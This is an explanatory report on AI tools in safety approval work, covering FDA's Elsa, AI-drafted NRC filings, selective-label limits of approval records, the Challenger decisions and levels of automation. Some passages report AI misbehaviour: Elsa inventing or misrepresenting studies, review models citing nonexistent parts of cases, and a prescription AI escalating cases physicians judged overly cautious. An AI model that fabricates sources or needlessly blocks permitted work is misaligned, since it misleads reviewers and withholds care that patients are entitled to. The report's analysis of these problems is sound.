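Irrelevant lessons waste time, but the approver can see that they are irrelevant. Nothing on the screen shows that the system has missed a hazard, and a busy supervisor may take a short list of gaps as a sign that the permit is sound. Developers would need permits with known omissions to measure how often the system misses hazards.

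The lack of such an answer key also limits a more detailed study of gap checking. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four language models review four published assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe or secure enough for a stated use. One case was for an infusion pump that delivers painkillers. With four review criteria, three prompt styles and five runs of each combination, they collected 960 reviews.

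The infusion pump's case included a claim that its makers had dealt with the risk of overdose, but gave no evidence for it. DeepSeek-R1 found the gap and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. Gemini 2.0 Flash also found it, but reported that a claim about underdose lacked evidence too, although the case supplied some. The two claims had the same label, which probably caused the confusion.

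All four models missed some unsupported claims and sometimes referred to nonexistent parts of a case. They also criticised cases for relying on outside documents that the researchers had not given them. An approver's tool would make the same mistake if an application referred to a stress report stored in another system.

One of the researchers rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). DeepSeek-R1, given detailed instructions and an example, averaged 1.1 to 1.3 across the four criteria for how informative its reviews were, but 1.9 to 3.0 for how useful they were. A review can therefore be specific and well explained without helping much. The models agreed with one another about the quality of the cases about as often as they would by chance. All four models are now well out of date, so the kinds of error they made are probably more informative than their scores. Yu and colleagues had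 no complete list of the real flaws in each case, so they could not calculate what share the models found.

### Elsa and invented citations

The FDA launched Elsa, a language model for its staff, on 2 June 2025, about four weeks ahead of schedule. Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, said one reviewer had told him Elsa cut a task from two or three days to six minutes. Within days of the launch, some staff told the trade publication Regulatory Focus (2025) that the tool was accurate and helpful, while others said it could give wrong answers.

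In July, CNN interviewed six current and former employees. Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies* reports that three of them said Elsa invented studies, although some also found it useful for meeting notes and summaries. According to CNN's story as carried by NBC Palm Springs (2025), Elsa could not open many of the documents reviewers needed. The news organisation NOTUS also reported citations to nonexistent studies, according to EHN's *New AI tool at FDA faces trust issues and tech growing pains*. These accounts show that Elsa has invented studies, but not how often.

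Language models invent citations because they generate text that fits a pattern, and a made-up reference can fit as well as a real one. Even a low error rate matters in a long document. If each citation independently had a 2 percent chance of being false, a memo with 40 citations would have a 55 percent chance of containing at least one false citation (1 − 0.98⁴⁰).

Retrieval helps because the model can cite documents that the search program has found. A conventional program can then check that each cited document exists and that any quoted passage appears in it. Checking whether the document supports the claim is harder. CNN's sources said that Elsa also misrepresented real studies, and such an error would pass both automatic checks. A reviewer has to read the source to catch it.

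This checking takes time, and one employee told CNN that the extra vigilance Elsa required wasted a lot of it, Futurism reported. FDA officials later estimated that staff had spent about half their time gathering information, according to Turow's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*. If AI cut that part of the work by 80 percent, a review would take 40 percent less time. If checking the AI's output then took a tenth of the original review time, the saving would fall to 30 percent. A reviewer may well finish one task in minutes, but the whole review will speed up much less.

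In December 2025 the FDA gave staff AI agents for multistep tasks, including premarket reviews, and reported that more than 70 percent of employees used Elsa voluntarily. On 6 May 2026 it released Elsa 4.0 together with HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's data systems. Staff previously had to find documents and load them into Elsa themselves (Athni, 2026, *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*). They can now search the agency's own records through it. The agency had also replaced Elsa's underlying model by the May release.

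Someone reviewing a new implant could, for example, search in one place for earlier clearances of similar devices, trial results and reports of injuries. Elsa 4.0 can also convert scanned files to searchable text, which could let reviewers use old precedents again. But Athni warns that a retrieval error can spread through a review when one system supplies all of it.

HALO addresses the complaint about missing documents more directly than the one about invented studies. FDA officials say that Elsa now uses retrieval with traceable sources and that experts verify its output, but Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* says it is unclear to what extent Elsa may still produce false citations.

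Even perfect citations would leave two problems. AI may report that 100 papers find a substance dangerous and three do not, without considering which studies were better, as FDA official Steven Musser pointed out. Reviewers may also be legally barred from using the most similar precedent in the archive, because the FDA may not use one company's application to inform its review of another's, according to Turow. The agency says it divides HALO's data by centre, such as the centres for drugs and for biological products, but that would not by itself separate two drug companies' applications to the same centre.

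Officials have given few figures on the quality of reviews. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told Congress in April 2026 that more than 90 percent of FDA reviewers used AI tools, but that figure doesn't measure how well they reviewed applications. The agency also reports 98 percent accuracy for AI-assisted redaction of confidential text. Redaction is a different task from judging a drug, and the text to be removed is usually in the document already.

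Several of the people behind the programme had left by July 2026, including the agency's AI chief, its acting chief information officer and Makary (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). Kyle Diamantas, who succeeded Makary as acting commissioner, called AI a top priority but resigned effective 4 December, and Sara Brenner is to take over (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). The agency still uses such tools, though one of its web pages now calls them "super intelligence" (FDA, 2026), as a presidential order requires.

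### When applicants use AI too

Applicants can use the same technology to write their requests. In March 2026 the US Department of Energy (2026) announced that Everstar's AI tool Gordian had turned preliminary safety documents for a generic gas-cooled reactor into 208 pages of an NRC licence application. This took about a day, and the department estimates that a team of people would have needed four to six weeks.

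The comparison is rough. Four to six weeks is how long such work typically takes, and no team wrote the same document to compare against. The single day covers generating the text but not the expert's check. The tool produced one chapter, which the expert considered up to the standard expected of a "Revision 0", or first version, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026).

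Gordian cited its sources and identified missing information, but it had trouble distinguishing safety limits from operating ranges. Suppose a reactor's coolant normally runs at 700 to 750 °C and must never exceed 850 °C. A draft that gave 850 °C as the top of the normal range would leave no safety margin. A gap checker might miss the error, because the application would contain a number in the right place and cite a real document.

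The department plans to add a reviewing agent that checks AI drafts against NRC guidance before anyone submits them. Drug companies are also building tools to check their own applications, according to Turow, and FDA officials have told them to expect the agency to use AI on their filings. Nuclear plants are adopting AI as well. Atomic Canyon launched an assistant for the US fleet in August 2026, World Nuclear News reported in *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). By October, operators of most of the country's 94 reactors had accepted an offer to bring AI into their operations, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026).

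If applicants run a gap checker before they file, reviewers should receive fewer incomplete applications and need to ask fewer routine questions. But reviewers will learn less from seeing that an application is complete. An applicant who forgets a required gas test may have been careless elsewhere, and software that fills in the missing entry removes that warning.

The applicant's and reviewer's tools may also miss the same gaps. If each misses 10 percent of serious gaps and their errors are independent, only 1 percent will get past both. If they use the same model and guidance, the figure could be close to 10 percent. Reviewers could reduce this risk by using a different model from the applicant's, or by reading some sections before they look at the software's output.

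An NRC rule finalised in October 2026 will make independent comparison more important. It lets companies support a commercial reactor application with analyses and test data from government demonstration reactors (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). The applicant must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. These differences are much like CATO's distinctions, and an applicant who wants a quick approval has a reason to list few of them. NRC reviewers could use software to compile a separate list from the two reactors' safety analyses, then ask about any difference missing from the applicant's list.

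## What past approvals can and cannot show about safety

Software that predicts dispositions and software that retrieves precedents both rely on the same argument for learning from the record:

1. Competent people made the past decisions.
2. What they approved mostly did not fail.
3. A new request that resembles an approved one is therefore probably safe.

Past approvals are some evidence of safety, because many approvers know their parts or plants well, and so are years of service without an accident. But each step in the argument from these records to safety can be wrong, and collecting more records of the same kind often doesn't help.

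### Decisions, disagreement and reasons

Competent engineers make mistakes, and the archive does not show which decisions were mistaken. If an engineer accepts a bracket that is too weak, the file reads "use as is", just as it would for a sound one. A model trained on such files learns to accept similar brackets, and a test against the archive then counts its error as a correct answer.

Approvers also disagree. Suppose one engineer approves 95 percent of requests, a colleague approves 75 percent, and their manager splits similar requests evenly between them. A model trained on their files without their names will give a typical request about an 85 percent chance of approval. That figure is well calibrated against the archive, but it matches neither engineer's approval rate and does not show which of them is right. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* similarly notes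 that medical records alone cannot show whether two groups of patients differ in their health or only in how doctors diagnosed them. Likewise, a workshop that scraps twice as many blades as another may have worse blades or stricter engineers.

Raw agreement rates can make approvers look more consistent than they are. Two engineers who each approved 90 percent of requests at random would still agree on 82 percent of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

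κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*),

where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* the agreement expected by chance. If the two engineers agree on 85 percent of requests, kappa is only 0.17, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

People can all agree on a decision and still be wrong, for example because they learned from the same manual and share its errors. *Assessment of Aircraft Engine Blade Inspection Performance Using Attribute Agreement Analysis* therefore considers separately whether different people make the same decision about the same blade and whether the decisions they all agree on are correct.

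A written rationale could help a reader judge whether a decision was sound, provided it contains the approver's real reasons. But approvers often write it after deciding, and they know an auditor may read it, so they have an incentive to list what supports the decision and leave out their doubts.

Summaries lose still more information. In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) describes how NASA reviewed the risks before each space shuttle launch. Engineers began with thick packages of charts and arguments that could last all day. By the time a case reached the top review, it had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and the contradictory data was gone.

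Outsiders can also misread what the record contains. After the shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, a presidential commission reported that a 1977 memo had called the design of the booster rockets "unacceptable". Vaughan found the memo, which called *making no change* to the design unacceptable and listed changes that would fix it. In another memo, an engineer warned of "catastrophe", a formal NASA category that covered more than 700 shuttle parts, but an outsider could read the word as an alarm. A language model that reads an organisation's files without knowing its vocabulary could easily make the same mistakes.

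### Outcomes exist only for approved requests

An approval may have been wrong even if the part hasn't failed. Suppose engineers approve 100 brackets, each with a 1 in 50 chance of breaking in flight. About 98 will hold, but all 100 approvals were wrong. A correctly approved part can also fail because somebody later damages it.

Serious failures are often so rare that a long run of successes is weak evidence of safety. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 launches, while the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about 1 in 100, as Allinson (1998) recounts in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*. Shuttles had returned safely from all 24 flights before Challenger's last. Even if Feynman was right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79 percent, so that record could not show which estimate was correct.

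Refused requests have no outcomes. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes this difficulty using the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. Likewise, a manufacturer never learns whether a scrapped bracket would have held.

In an invented example, people approve 900 of 1,000 requests, and 9 of the 900 fail, a failure rate of 1 percent. A model given the same requests would also approve 900. People had approved 860 of these, of which 5 failed. They had refused the other 40, so nobody knows how many of those would have failed.

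| Failures among the 40 refused requests | Model's failures among 900 approvals | Model's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.56% |
| 4 | 9 | 1%, the same as people |
| 10 | 15 | 1.7% |
| 40 | 45 | 5% |

The model's failure rate could therefore be anywhere from just over half the people's rate to five times that rate. The model replaces 40 requests that people approved, 4 of which failed, with 40 whose outcomes are unknown. It is safer than the people only if fewer than 4 of the replacements would fail.

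A developer who tested the model only on requests with known outcomes would find 5 failures in 860, or 0.58 percent, and might conclude that the model was much safer than the approvers. Lenders have run into the same problem, because testing a credit model only on approved applicants systematically misrepresents its accuracy for all applicants, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

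More records of the same kind would not narrow the range. With 10,000 requests in the same proportions, the model's failure rate could still be anywhere from 0.56 to 5 percent. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) shows that estimates of a model's largest losses have the same problem, even with unlimited data.

Approved requests may be a poor guide to how refused requests with similar files would have turned out, because the approver may have known something that is not in the file. An engineer might refuse one of two apparently identical brackets after phoning the supplier and learning that the drill used on it was worn. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats this possibility as a reason to report a range of results unless the analyst can justify stronger assumptions.

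Mansouri's method makes the assumption explicit. The analyst chooses a number Γ, the largest factor by which the odds of failure could differ between refused and approved requests that look the same on file. If approved requests fail with probability *p*, similar refused ones then fail with a probability of at most

Γ*p* / (1 − *p* + Γ*p*).

Suppose the files in the example contain nothing that distinguishes one request from another, so that *p* is 1 percent. With Γ = 2, at most about 2 percent of the refused requests would fail, and the model would clearly be safer than the people. With Γ = 11, the limit is 10 percent, or 4 of the 40, and the model has no safety advantage. We cannot determine Γ from the archive, but a value of 11 is quite believable if approvers are good at their job, since they are supposed to refuse the dangerous requests.

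Lakkaraju and colleagues offer a partial solution called contraction. It starts with the most lenient approver, who might have approved 95 percent of requests, because the outcomes of those approved requests are known. Analysts remove the ones the model rates riskiest until those left make up 90 percent of all the requests that approver received. They then compare the failure rate of the remainder with that of a stricter approver who approved 90 percent.

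The comparison is fair only if both approvers received similar requests, as judges do when a court assigns cases at random. Manufacturers often assign requests by difficulty instead. Boeing's terms, for example, reserve critical parts for its own engineers. Contraction also gives no information about requests that even the most lenient approver refused.

Another option is to find out what would have happened if some of the refused requests had been approved. For instance, an engineer can load a scrapped bracket until it breaks. In the example, the manufacturer should test brackets from the 40 refused requests that the model would approve. The other 60 don't affect the model's failure rate, because the model would refuse them too. If engineers tested 20 of the 40 and all were sound, the highest possible failure rate would fall from 5 to 2.8 percent.

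Mansouri tested a similar rule for choosing cases, using loans whose repayments were known but hidden from the method. Revealing the best-chosen 16 percent or so of hidden outcomes removed a median of 61 percent of the uncertainty, while revealing the same share at random removed 16 percent. Some approval decisions leave no outcome to reveal. If a supervisor refuses a welding permit, the job never takes place under those conditions, so nobody can find out whether the vapour would have ignited.

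### Resemblance to an approved case

Even a correct approval can be a poor guide to the next request. A bracket with a misplaced hole may have held for ten years on one aircraft, but a heavier version puts more load on the same part. Engineers may also have tightened the acceptance criterion since the approval.

An approval that relies on an earlier one can repeat its mistakes. Most medical devices in the US reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, called the predicate. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* points out that equivalence only shows that a device is no worse than its predicate, so if the predicate is dangerous, the new device may be too. According to *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices*, 4.3 percent of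 devices cleared this way had a predicate under an ongoing recall. Devices whose predicates had a history of recalls were also more likely to be recalled themselves.

Tracing an approval back through earlier ones doesn't always lead to a good reason for it. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 11 meshes, each with more than 100 later devices descended from it. Two of the 11 went on sale before the present system existed, so the FDA's website has no evidence on them. Six others were missing the legally required summaries. The last three had summaries that mentioned bench tests without giving details and included no clinical data. Software that retrieved these files would find almost no evidence to support the many approvals.

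Small differences can also add up. If each new concession allows a crack 10 percent longer than the last, the allowed crack after ten concessions is 2.6 times the original length, even though each request closely resembled the one before. Unlike a similarity score, Boeing's ban on reusing an approval for a more severe flaw guards against this.

### The Challenger launch decisions

Exceptions to a standard can change the standard, and Vaughan argues that this happened at NASA. The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas burned through. Engineers had been finding damaged O-rings on returned boosters for years.

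The commission's report suggested that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly broken safety rules. Vaughan started from the same idea but dropped it 13 months into her research, after finding that the supposed violations she had picked for close study complied with NASA's rules. For example, managers had repeatedly "waived" a restriction on launching with the O-ring problem, which the commission took to mean that they had ignored it. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after extra review.

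Vaughan found that the same sequence kept recurring. Engineers discovered damage after a flight and treated it as a possible danger. They analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and set a numerical limit for the damage. When the next flight succeeded, the decision became a precedent for flying with similar damage. The limits gradually widened, although nobody decided to lower the standard. Vaughan calls this the *normalization of deviance*.

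She attributes it partly to tight budgets and schedules, which made compromises over safety seem normal. The way information flowed through NASA also hid how serious the problem was. Some flights came back with no damage, so the warning signs were mixed, and once damage became common, it seemed routine. The engineers who opposed the final launch had earlier helped prepare the charts that accepted the risk.

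A search for precedents would have had the same weakness. The coldest earlier launch, at 53°F (12°C) in January 1985, produced the worst O-ring damage seen until then. On the eve of Challenger's launch, with temperatures of 22 to 26°F (−6 to −3°C) forecast, the search would probably have returned that flight as the closest match on temperature. Its record would have shown an approved launch and a safe return. An engineer could read the damage as a warning, but a model trained only on dispositions and outcomes would have counted the flight as evidence for launching. Allinson recounts that Feynman compared the shuttle to a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam. The bridge may still be standing, but it has no safety margin because its designers never intended the beam to crack.

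The main reply to Vaughan is that she underestimates power. The sociologist Charles Perrow (1999) thought the launch went ahead because managers overrode engineers, and wrote in *Normal Accidents* that "we miss a great deal when we substitute culture for power." *O-rings and production pressure* (2019) supports this view with the memoir of Allan McDonald, a senior manager at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters. In a teleconference the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, and NASA managers objected strongly. Thiokol's executives then spoke privately with their engineers, who did not change their advice. One executive told the vice president of engineering to take off his "engineering hat", and the company reversed its recommendation. McDonald refused to sign it, so his boss did. NASA was considering a second supplier and had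 delayed a large contract, which together could have cost Thiokol more than a billion dollars.

Vaughan answers that even NASA's harshest critics, including McDonald, did not accuse anyone of knowingly breaking safety rules that night. *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision* (Meiksins, 1997) finds most of her case persuasive but objects that following the rules doesn't prove good faith. It also notes that she had fairly limited access to events inside Thiokol, where engineers may have been more worried than the documents show. Allinson objects on moral grounds that calling the launch a mistake hides the responsibility of the people who chose to go ahead.

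Vaughan's account better explains the years of accepted damage, because managers and engineers agreed on those decisions, while Perrow's better fits the final night. Both accounts reveal problems for software that learns from approvals. In the years Vaughan describes, the files recorded judgements that were sincere but wrong. On the final night, an archive that kept only the final recommendation would have recorded a vice president's signed approval but not the engineers' advice against it.

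### When AI-shaped approvals become training data

Once approvers start using an AI system, such as the one for turbine repair, its advice can influence the decisions that developers later use to retrain it. Suppose engineers without the AI accept a certain kind of flaw 60 percent of the time. A model trained on their decisions recommends "use as is" for all such flaws, because that is the most common decision. If the recommendation persuades half the engineers who would otherwise have refused, the acceptance rate rises to 80 percent. The model's measured accuracy also rises from 60 to 80 percent, though its recommendations have not changed. After retraining, it will give these flaws an 80 percent chance of acceptance. If engineers defer more to a more confident model, the next round of records will show an even higher acceptance rate.

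A system that learns from outcomes can instead go wrong because of its own decisions about which cases to accept. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that a model that makes these decisions and then retrains on the results can end up as far from the right model as the range of possible models allows.

The proof uses a simple example that can be pictured as lending. Every applicant would repay, but 90 percent are one type and 10 percent another. If the first model accepts only the rarer type, the lender sees only their repayments. Retraining then makes the model as favourable as possible to the rarer type and as unfavourable as possible to the common one, even though the best available model would treat the two alike. The example's model is too simple to favour one type without disfavouring the other, so the example shows what can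 go wrong but not how often it will.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose using the real outcome for each accepted case and a pessimistic estimate for each refused one. In lending experiments, the results came close to those of training with every outcome known. But the method needs limits on how likely refused cases are to turn out well, and it is more useful when those limits are narrower. As with Mansouri's Γ, much of the information needed to set them has to come from outside the archive.

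### Improving the record

Organisations can have a panel decide a sample of old requests again without seeing the original decision, any AI output or what happened later. This shows how much approvers disagree and can expose past errors. The review also covers refused requests, which accident records do not. If three panellists each independently err on 10 percent of requests, their majority decision will be wrong on 2.8 percent.

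Panellists from the same organisation, however, are unlikely to make independent errors. Managers and engineers at NASA agreed that O-ring damage was an acceptable risk, and a panel of their colleagues would probably have agreed too. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) recommends training on experts' consistent decisions only where there is reason to think the consistency comes from expertise. Panellists also see only the file, so they may mark a good decision as an error if the original approver learned something by phone.

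It therefore makes sense to keep the panel's judgements separate from known outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological patients. It uses standard measures of accuracy for patients whose outcomes are certain. For the rest, whose chances of recovery doctors never observed, it compares predictions with experts' guesses, which it treats as imperfect.

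Linking approvals to later incidents provides evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the file. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, used clearance numbers to match 3,194 devices with the FDA's recall database. Of these, 197 devices (6.2 percent) had been recalled, but only 11 recalls were in the most serious class. Eleven cases are too few for a model to learn much about which devices are dangerous. Matching also requires an identifier that appears in both databases, and a permit to work may not have one.

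Incident rates can mislead even when incidents are linked to the correct approvals. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) reported in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* that devices that went through the FDA's more demanding approval process had 2.7 times the hazard of recall of 510(k) devices. The FDA reserves that process for devices that pose higher risks to begin with, so the difference does not show that stricter review makes devices more dangerous.

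The investigations themselves may be biased. Dekker and Nyce (2013), in *There is safety in power, or power in safety*, describe two Boeing 737 crashes that the manufacturer's representatives blamed on pilots pressing the wrong rudder pedal. The rudder's control units later turned out to need an expensive fix. If a database had recorded "pilot error", a model trained on it would have rated the rudder as safe. Perrow similarly describes four ship collisions in which official reports left out evidence that would have made the owners liable. That evidence later came out in court.

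Structured rationales make reasons easier to search and compare. A form might ask for the criterion, the evidence the approver relied on, the closest precedent and how it differs, any conditions, and any objections from colleagues. Asking for objections would have helped with the Challenger file. If the form also records when the approver completed each field, later readers can tell which reasons were written before the decision.

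But people can fill in a form without thinking, as some do with permits to work. NASA had a structured process too, and the words "acceptable risk" appeared in all its engineering risk assessments. If an AI system drafts the rationale and the approver only signs it, the archive will contain neat explanations that may not have influenced the decision.

Organisations can record which decisions were AI-assisted. A useful record would include the model's version, its recommendation, whether the approver saw it before deciding, and any provisional decision the approver had already made. Developers could then leave assisted decisions out of the training data or give them less weight.

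Leaving out AI-assisted decisions becomes harder as use of the system spreads. If approvers use it for 95 percent of 1,000 requests a year, only 50 unassisted decisions remain, and these may be unusual cases that the software couldn't handle. An approver who has worked with the system for years may also have learned to follow its patterns, even when it is switched off. And a decision won't be marked as assisted if someone quietly asks a chatbot that isn't connected to the archive.

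## Levels of automation in an approval process

The *level of automation* is how much of a task the system does instead of the person. Software that finds precedents leaves almost all of an approval to the approver, while software that issues approvals by itself leaves almost nothing. The level largely determines who could catch a mistake before a weak bracket is used in flight or a welder starts work on an uncleaned tank.

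### Ten levels and four stages

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation for controlling undersea vehicles. In the version that engineers now usually quote, the computer:

1. offers no help, so the person does everything
2. lists the options
3. narrows the options to a few
4. suggests one option
5. carries out its suggestion if the person approves
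6. carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time
7. acts, then informs the person
8. acts, and informs the person only if asked
9. acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it
10. decides and acts without involving the person at all

For approvals, the biggest step is from level 5 to level 6. If the approver is busy, a request waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6, because the system treats no response as approval.

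A single number doesn't show which part of the work the computer does. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore split a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice. For a bracket with a misplaced hole, these stages might be finding similar concessions, estimating the bracket's remaining strength, picking a disposition and releasing the part. Software could do the whole search for similar concessions while a person picks the disposition without its help.

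### Aviation and nuclear scales

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has its own levels for AI. *Collaboration with Automation* (Drogoul and Palanque, 2024) describes them as they stood in the agency's 2023 roadmap. Level 1 systems assist a person by augmenting what they can do (1A) or helping them decide (1B). At level 2, people and AI work as a team. Level 3 systems decide and act by themselves. A person can override a 3A system but not a 3B system, which might take over if a pilot loses consciousness.

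EASA divides level 2 into *cooperation* (2A), in which the person and the AI work together but have different goals, and *collaboration* (2B), in which they share one. In a cooperative approval, the software's goal might be a complete file and the engineer's a sound decision. In a collaborative approval, both would work to determine whether the bracket is safe, with the software proposing a stress calculation and the engineer correcting its assumptions. Approvers may have reason to prefer cooperation, because an engineer who has worked out an answer with the software can no longer check it independently.

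The NRC's 2023 strategic plan for AI describes four "notional" levels of automation, meant for AI in the nuclear industry rather than for the agency's own reviews. At level 1, "insight", a machine assists human decisions. At level 2, "collaboration", it makes recommendations that a person vets and carries out. At level 3, the machine decides under human supervision, and at level 4 it decides without it. The NRC would therefore classify a tool that only makes recommendations as level 2, while EASA would probably classify the same tool as level 1B.

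The table below places six approval tasks on the ten-level scale, next to the closest EASA and NRC levels. The matches are approximate because neither agency wrote its levels for approvals. The ten-level column covers only the choice of disposition, so precedent search is at level 1 even if the software gathers all the evidence.

| What the software does | What the approver does | Ten-level scale | EASA | NRC |
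|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieves precedents | Reads them and decides | 1 | 1A | 1 |
| Flags gaps in the application | Checks them and decides | 1 | 1A | 1 |
| Recommends a disposition | Accepts or rejects it | 4 | 1B | 2 |
| Pre-fills an approval | Signs or declines | 5 | 1B or 2A | 2 |
| Approves unless vetoed | Can stop it in time | 6 | 3A | 3 |
| Approves alone | At most checks afterwards | 7–10 | 3A or 3B | 3 or 4 |

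### How a low level can settle the outcome

Suppose a tool only sorts a day's 60 permit requests by estimated risk. The supervisor spends 20 minutes on each of the first 20 and two minutes on each of the other 40, which fills an eight-hour day. The tool recommends nothing, so it stays at level 1, but its ranking largely determines the outcome of the last 40 requests because it determines how little time they get. If it ranks a dangerous request 45th, the supervisor will spend two minutes on it and may well approve it.

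Drafting can have a similar effect. If a tool writes a rationale for approval before the engineer has decided, accepting the request may take five minutes, while refusing it may take two hours because the engineer has to write a new rationale. The tool then works much like a pre-filled approval at level 5, though the manufacturer may think of it as a writing aid. A tool that also drafted the case for refusal would leave more of the choice to the engineer.

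Errors in gathering information can also be decisive. Drogoul and Palanque cite a system for spotting debris on runways that was about 94 percent accurate. It found 1,566 objects and missed 215, or 12 percent of those present. If an airport relied on it alone, nobody would know to check whether the missed objects were dangerous.

At level 6, the approver may have a veto but rarely be able to use it. If 200 requests a day go ahead unless a supervisor with other duties objects within an hour, most will go ahead unread, and the system will in practice work at level 7.

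Drogoul and Palanque also present a seven-step scale that describes who has control, authority and responsibility. The roles reverse past the midpoint, and the person becomes an assistant to the system, which assigns tasks and monitors the work. An approver who spends the day answering the software's prompts and signing its drafts still has formal authority but has lost much of the control.

An organisation can measure a tool's real influence by varying the output and seeing how many outcomes change. For example, it could shuffle the order of some queues and compare approval rates for similar requests near the top and bottom. Experiments on how people use advice work similarly.

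### Deferral

A system can use different levels of automation for different requests. With *deferral*, it decides the cases it is most confident about and passes the rest to a person without a recommendation. Developers set the confidence threshold, for example by letting the system approve a request only if the estimated chance that the request is unsafe is 0.5 percent or less.

Suppose a system receives 1,000 requests and estimates that 600 of them each have a 0.5 percent chance of being unsafe. It approves those 600 automatically and passes the other 400 to a human approver. If the estimates are calibrated, about 600 × 0.005 = 3 of the automatic approvals will be of unsafe requests. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. If the real risk is 2 percent per request, the expected number rises to 12, but the system's output will look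 the same.

Whether three wrongful approvals are acceptable depends partly on the number human approvers would have made. If they would have wrongly approved four of the same 600, the system reduces the risk. It also depends on the costs. Refusing the misdrilled bracket became cheaper than approving it at a risk of about one in 10,000, so a limit of 0.5 percent would be 50 times too high for that part.

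The share of approvers' time saved can be smaller than the share of requests automated, because the system often handles the quick ones. For example, if a system handles 600 of 1,000 requests, and those 600 would have taken an approver two minutes each while the other 400 take 30 minutes each, automating 60 percent of the requests saves only 20 of 220 hours, or 9 percent.

A confidence limit may also fail on unfamiliar requests. A model might rate a bracket made of a new alloy as very safe because the rest of its file looks like an ordinary bracket's. Developers can add rules that send a request to a human approver, however confident the model is, when for instance the material is new or a measurement is missing.

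Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in a Utah pilot, has released figures on how often the AI defers to a physician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covers the first five months, when physicians still reviewed every case. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and called 31 percent of the escalations overly cautious. Per 1,000 requests, that is about 65 recommended renewals that the first physician did not approve and 87 escalations that physicians considered overly cautious.

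Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would reduce needless escalations but would probably also let through more renewals that a physician would question. The AI would have more influence over outcomes even though its formal level of automation had not changed.

Doctronic also reports 97 percent agreement with doctors, but this is less impressive than it sounds because it counts every renewal that either of two physicians found appropriate. The second physician reviewed a case when the first asked for more information instead of approving the renewal. Apparently the second physician reviewed only these disputed renewals, so the second review could raise the figure but not lower it. Two physicians who each approved 91 percent of requests at random would score 99 percent on this measure.

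Both physicians also relied on information the AI had gathered, so their agreement would not reveal a question the AI had failed to ask the patient. Matt Pavelle, the other founder, said of this phase that doctors were in the loop but "the AI is still doing all the work."

These figures may greatly overstate how many requests the AI completes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites data that Doctronic gave the state, in which the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests from January through September. The two sets of figures may cover different requests.

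### Utah's acne prescriptions

Doctronic's AI only renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI from another company, Nolla Health, issues the first prescription. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with an app. The pilot covers only mild to moderate acne, and the app refers severe or complex cases to a doctor (Sunil, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, 2026). *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments.

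*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which the level of automation rises in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. On the ten-level scale, the AI moves from level 5 to level 7 after the first 100 patients.

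Accounts of the details differ. In *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*, Leib (2026) quotes the company as saying that two physicians independently approve each prescription in the first stage, and that a physician reviews 10 percent of prescriptions each month in the last stage. Physicians would also review every case that involves a side effect or an escalation. If the two physicians really work independently, the first stage is a considerably stronger check than it would be with one.

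Leib reports that Nolla must reach 95 percent agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events and get the state's written approval before it can move up a stage. The first stage must also last at least four weeks, and the second at least eight. Nolla cannot loosen its safety protocol by itself, because the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to sign any change.

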